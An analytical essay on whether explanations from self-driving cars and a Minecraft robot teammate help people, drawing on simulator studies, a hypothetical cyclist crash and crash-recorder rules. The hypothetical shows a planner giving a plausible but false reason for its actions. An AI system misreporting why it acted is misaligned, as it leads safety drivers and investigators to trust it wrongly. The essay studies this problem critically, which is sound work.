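The researchers put 39 people in a driving simulator with a virtual-reality headset and gave each of them three automated rides of about four minutes. On one ride, the spoken explanations were vague, calling a pedestrian a "road user" and a traffic light of any colour a "traffic sign". On the other two, they were specific but included deliberately added perception errors. One of these rides had a single error in 22 explanations, a car described as a van. The other had errors in 12 of 24, such as "moving because traffic light is switched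 off on my lane" when the light was green. None of the errors affected the driving. The table shows average answers on seven-point scales.

| | Vague | Specific, about 5% wrong | Specific, 50% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling of safety | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Wish to take over | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |

People did not feel safer with vague explanations than with specific ones that contained one small error. When half of the specific explanations were wrong, people felt significantly more anxious than on either of the other rides, but they felt significantly less safe only compared with the ride that had one small error.

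The effect on passengers' wish to take over is less clear. *Effects of Explanation Specificity on Passengers in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2023), an earlier report on the first two of these rides, concludes that specific explanations influenced this wish while vague ones did not. The later article reports a significant difference only between the vague ride and the one with 50% errors. The participants could not take control, so the study doesn't show whether anyone would have done so, or whether it would have helped.

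Omeiza and colleagues worry that honest detail may frighten passengers needlessly, since the errors were harmless, but the researchers had designed them to be harmless. On a real road, a car that misidentifies half of what it mentions would be dangerous, and a passenger would be right to be anxious. The vague explanations would have sounded the same however bad the car's perception was, so nobody could have used them to judge it. That might be tolerable for a passenger who can't intervene, but a safety driver needs the detail.

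### A robot teammate that explains itself

Explanations also take attention. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022) measured understanding and performance separately in two experiments with a simulated robot in the video game Minecraft. The robot chose its actions with small decision trees, each with four possible outcomes. People received no explanation, a short phrase giving the robot's current decision, or a drawing of the whole tree with the active branch highlighted. Both kinds of explanation were faithful because they came directly from the rules that controlled the robot.

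In the first experiment, 48 people watched the robot work. Every two minutes, the researchers blanked the screen and asked them what was happening, how the robot made decisions and what it would do next. The explanations made no measurable difference to what people noticed. Both the phrase and the tree helped them understand the robot's decisions, but only the tree helped them predict its next actions.

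In the second experiment, 30 people each built an 89-part house with the robot as fast as they could. The robot collected and crafted materials, and only the human could build. Paleja and colleagues divided the participants into 13 novices and 17 experts by how fast they had built the house alone.

Novices finished sooner with the short phrase than with no explanation, but the tree did not speed them up. Experts were slower with explanations than without them, and also slower when the display added the robot's guess about what the human was doing. Paleja and colleagues suspect that the experts could already anticipate a cooperative robot well enough, so reading the explanations took more time than it saved. The groups are small, and the researchers divided participants into novices and experts after looking at the data.

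Across both groups, people rated the robot with the tree as more intelligent and a better teammate than the robot without explanations, even though the tree helped neither group build faster. A company that relied on a satisfaction survey would therefore have chosen the tree.

Reading explanations can slow a driver's reactions. Manhua Wang's *Designing Explainable In-vehicle Interfaces for Conditionally Automated Driving* reports a simulator study with 39 participants. Drivers preferred more information, but receiving it may have slowed their response to hazards. At 36 km/h, a half-second delay adds five metres to the distance the car travels before the driver brakes.

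### When a false reason raises trust

A fluent explanation is most dangerous when it hides a weakness that the person in the car needs to know about. Suppose a test car's planner has learned to respond to the brake lights of cars slowing down behind cyclists, but not to the cyclists themselves. The car stops for these brake lights all morning, and each time the screen shows "stopping because there is a cyclist ahead". There is a cyclist every time, so after twenty stops the safety driver relaxes. In the afternoon, a cyclist is waiting to turn on an otherwise empty road. With no brake lights ahead, the car approaches at 10 metres per second without slowing.

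Suppose the safety driver decides to brake when the cyclist is 20 metres away, needs one second to press the pedal and then slows the car by 6 metres per second squared. The car travels

10 + 10² / (2 × 6) ≈ 18.3 metres

and stops just in time. If the screen has taught her to give the car half a second longer, it has only five metres left when the braking begins and hits the cyclist at about 23 km/h. "Stopping because the car ahead is braking" would have been a less reassuring thing to read all morning, and it would have warned her. In the CW-Net cyclist test, a display that revealed this kind of weakness did make the safety driver more cautious.

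Kaufman and colleagues' experiment could not have detected the problem, because they counted an explanation as correct if it matched the scene, and every sentence on the screen that morning did. Their participants could catch a mismatch by looking at the road, but no one can tell which signal a planner used that way.

Some indirect evidence suggests that people would believe the false reason. Kaufman and colleagues cite work by Cabitza and co-authors in which non-experts tended to miss wrong explanations and believe the system anyway. Omeiza and colleagues cite research in which placebo explanations, which contain no useful information, had positive effects similar to those of real ones, so they did not include a ride without explanations. Kaufman and colleagues had no such condition either. Their results therefore show that visibly wrong text lowers trust, but not how much a correct-sounding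 explanation raises trust compared with no explanation.

Defenders of imperfect explanations can reply that people often learn a system's limits from partial information. A passenger who hears a car describe three vans as buses learns something about its perception, even if she knows nothing about its planner. People on the 50% ride became more anxious although nobody had told them the error rate, which supports this view. *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022) reports that well-designed explanations helped drivers judge a car's behaviour accurately in unexpected situations. Omeiza and colleagues describe a study in which an animated heartbeat showed operators the car's level of uncertainty and helped them adjust their trust.

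An explanation can reveal a car's limits when it goes wrong for the same reasons as the driving, which may happen when both depend on one perception system. But edits to the reasoning of driving models have shown that the text can stay convincing while the driving gets worse, so a manufacturer can't assume that its explanations will reveal the car's limits.

The explanations in these experiments also differ from those of a current driving model, which writes a trace before planning its own trajectory. Kaufman and colleagues wrote their texts themselves, while Omeiza and colleagues used templates and then adjusted the results. A direct test would divide safety drivers into groups that receive no text, text based on the planner's actual rules, or equally fluent text based only on the scene. After an hour, each driver would face a situation that the planner handles badly, and the researchers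 would record what the driver expected the car to do and how soon they braked. A questionnaire about trust would be useful only alongside those two measurements, because trust in that car ought to be low. The same design would work for graphs, with a drawing of the edges that mattered to the planner in place of the text.

### Evidence after a crash

Investigators have more time than a safety driver, but they depend on what the car recorded. UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020 for automated lane keeping, requires a recorder that stores the times of certain events, including switching the system on or off, asking the driver to take over, starting an emergency manoeuvre and detecting a collision. For some events, the recorder also stores a type of cause, such as a system failure that led to a request to take over. This doesn't explain why the planner chose a particular path, and the regulation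 as adopted doesn't require such an explanation.

Omeiza and colleagues argue that self-driving cars should explain their decisions partly to satisfy transparency rules such as Article 12 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. That article requires organisations to tell people clearly how they use personal data, but it doesn't specify what a car must record for crash investigators.

*Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* suggests storing a history of actions and explanations for forensic use. How much such a history would prove depends on how the car produced the sentences. Suppose an investigator thinks it equally likely that the cone or the shadow made the car brake, and finds "slowing down because of the cone" in the log. Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

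new odds = old odds × P(sentence | cone caused it) / P(sentence | shadow caused it).

If the text comes from a captioner that mentions the cone in 90% of cases whatever the planner did, the ratio is 0.9 / 0.9 = 1, and the sentence is no evidence that the cone was the cause. If the text depends partly on the planner, and mentions the cone in 90% of cases when the cone was the cause and 60% when the shadow was, the ratio is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, which raises the probability that the cone was the cause from 50% to 60%.

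Now suppose the investigator reruns the planner on the recorded images with the cone removed, and the car drives on. If the car would do so 95% of the time when the cone was the cause and 5% of the time when the shadow was, the likelihood ratio is 19 and the probability that the cone was the cause rises to 95%. These figures are invented, and a clumsy edit to the images or a second sufficient cause could make the result misleading. Even a much less reliable rerun, though, would be better evidence than the sentence.

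To rerun the car's decision, investigators need the original sensor data, the exact software version and any random numbers the planner used. A timestamped list of events is not enough. Asking the model after the crash why it braked cannot replace a rerun, because the model would generate a new explanation from a recording that perhaps includes the outcome. A separate emergency system, rather than the model, may also have stopped the car, as in the CW-Net cyclist test.

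Investigators can still use the stored sentences to help choose which objects to remove first in a rerun, and to see what the people in the car had been told. They also look at the actions of the person at the wheel, as the NTSB did after the Uber crash in Tempe. If the safety driver in the cyclist example hits someone, an investigator will want to know why she waited, and the twenty reassuring messages from that morning will be part of the answer.
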